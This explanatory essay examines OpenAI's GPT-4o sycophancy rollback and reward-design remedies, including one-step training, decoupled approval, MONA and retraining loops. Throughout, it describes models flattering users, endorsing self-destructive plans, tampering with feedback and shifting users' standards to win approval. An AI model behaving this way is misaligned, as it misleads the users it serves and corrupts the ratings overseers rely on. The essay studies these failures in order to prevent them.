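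OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company published no experiment that separated these causes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the user ratings contributed.

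Before the release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this mistake. It measured thumbs ratings, which had been part of the reward earlier in development, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

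The episode looks like a case of the wrong reward, because users' immediate approval of flattery is enough to explain it. A changing reward may also have contributed. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. If users enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, a short trial would miss the change. But OpenAI released no figures on how individual users' ratings changed over time.

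OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. But it didn't say it would stop training on thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful. In comments reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

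OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could expose flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

### One-step training as a safeguard

A learner that gets credit only for the present verdict has no direct incentive to influence later ones. Suppose a model gives two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and receives verdicts $r_1$ and $r_2$. Training that credits the whole conversation multiplies the gradient for the first response by $r_1+r_2$:

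$$(r_1+r_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_1).$$

If the first response $y_1$ makes the user easier to please, the later reward $r_2$ rises, and training that counts $r_2$ reinforces $y_1$. One-step training uses only $r_1$, so it does not reward the model for changing the user.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed this idea in early posts on approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He argues that such an agent would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, and that it would "fail gracefully". If the overseer judged carelessly, the agent would do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work against its users. The drawback is that the agent gives up good plans whose merits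 the overseer can't recognise.

Christiano's argument depends on conditions he states elsewhere. In *Problem*, an Arbital post on reinforcement learning, he calls it an "apparently optimistic assumption" that the learner maximises its performance in each episode independently. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, also on Arbital, the learner's task is to maximise its total payoff for any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff rules. This is the oblivious case from bandit theory, in which earlier answers can't alter later rewards.

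#### Winning the present verdict by bad means

One-step training doesn't correct a wrong reward. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, conversations about therapy and politics had only one turn, so the model received no credit for later feedback, yet it still learned to encourage self-destructive plans and agree with extreme opinions. The model did not fail gracefully, but its simulated users rewarded what they wanted to hear, whereas Christiano's overseer thinks about an action for hours. Even so, Christiano notes that an agent maximising approval might seek out actions that the overseer rates highly only because of a misunderstanding.

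A response may also distort the verdict it receives. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) find that standard reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to tamper with feedback even when the agent optimises only for immediate approval. They propose "decoupled approval", which separates the action the agent takes from the action the human judges.

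To see why this could help, suppose that showing response $a$ puts the user in a good mood and adds $c(a)$ to whatever rating they give next. Ordinary training learns from $r(a)+c(a)$, so it reinforces responses that improve the user's mood. With decoupling, the model draws two responses independently, shows $a'$ and asks for a rating of $a$. The rating is then

$$r(a)+c(a').$$

Since $a'$ is independent of $a$, the extra term has the same average whichever response the user is judging, so it acts like a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupling gives the right incentives for a natural class of distortions.

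For a chat assistant, the user would have to read a second response to judge it, and that response might affect their mood too. Decoupling also can't help if users truly prefer the flattering text, because the preference is then part of $r(a)$.

#### Taking account of later consequences

A one-step learner needs some other way to account for harm that appears later. Christiano suggests letting the overseer wait to see the results before giving a rating. But he warns that the longer the overseer waits, the more likely a "good" plan is to be one that compromises their ability to judge, for example by replacing them with a more agreeable rater.

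One of his precautions is to give honest work nearly the maximum reward and detected manipulation a very low one. If honest work gets 0.95 on his scale from −1 to 1, successful manipulation gets 1 and detected manipulation gets −1, then manipulation has a higher expected reward than honest work only if it succeeds more than 97.5% of the time. This precaution works only if overseers detect attempts fairly often, and a user who enjoys flattery may never see it as manipulation.

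The alternative is to have the overseer predict long-term effects at the time of the action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines one-step optimisation with this kind of far-sighted approval. It aims to prevent multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways humans wouldn't want, even if humans can't detect what is wrong. David Lindner, one of the researchers, acknowledged on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent could still seek high approval by bad means within a single step.

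A developer could therefore ask a careful judge whether a reassuring response is likely to help the user next month, and reward the model immediately based on the judge's answer. The reward would then not depend on the user's short-sighted verdict or directly on the user's later behaviour. The method's value depends on whether the judge can predict how the response will affect the user.

#### When developers retrain repeatedly

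Live services retrain on users whom earlier versions have already influenced. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where "shift" means a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. They tested whether learners would cause such changes to improve their scores. Learners trained in the standard way on small batches did not do this, but adding an outer loop of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another, could reveal the hidden incentive to do so.

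A company can create an outer loop without intending to. Suppose version P wins 70% approval in both its first and second months. Version Q wins 66% in the first month but lowers users' standards, so it wins 80% in the second. One-step training on first-month verdicts favours P, but a manager who compares second-month approval would keep Q. That choice rewards Q's influence on users even if neither version was trained to influence them.

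Users can change even without such selection. Suppose users accustomed to flattery approve of 80% of flattering responses and 40% of plain ones, while other users approve of 60% of flattering responses and 65% of plain ones. Flattery then gets more approval overall if more than about 11% of users are accustomed to it. If the share starts at 15%, one-step training teaches the model to flatter. If a tenth of the remaining users then grow accustomed to flattery each month, about 76% are accustomed after a year, and approval has risen from 63% to 75%. Training never rewarded the model for changing users, but each round responded to preferences that earlier rounds had helped create.

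The risk is greater if the same process both learns what people want and acts on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, and warn that the agent may deliberately manipulate the learning. Freezing a fitted reward model during training prevents this within a round, but refitting it on new verdicts after each release lets the language model influence its reward between rounds.

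A service could measure the influence directly by randomly assigning some users to an older version for several months and the rest to the current one, then asking both groups to judge the same responses in the same contexts. It would need about 4,100 people per group, each giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 63% approval. It would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the service.

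If the groups disagreed, the developer would know that the assistant had changed people's standards, but not which standards to train for. People used to a flattering assistant might prefer it, while others might object to it. Counting more approvals couldn't settle which standards to use, because the result would depend on which group the developer asked.
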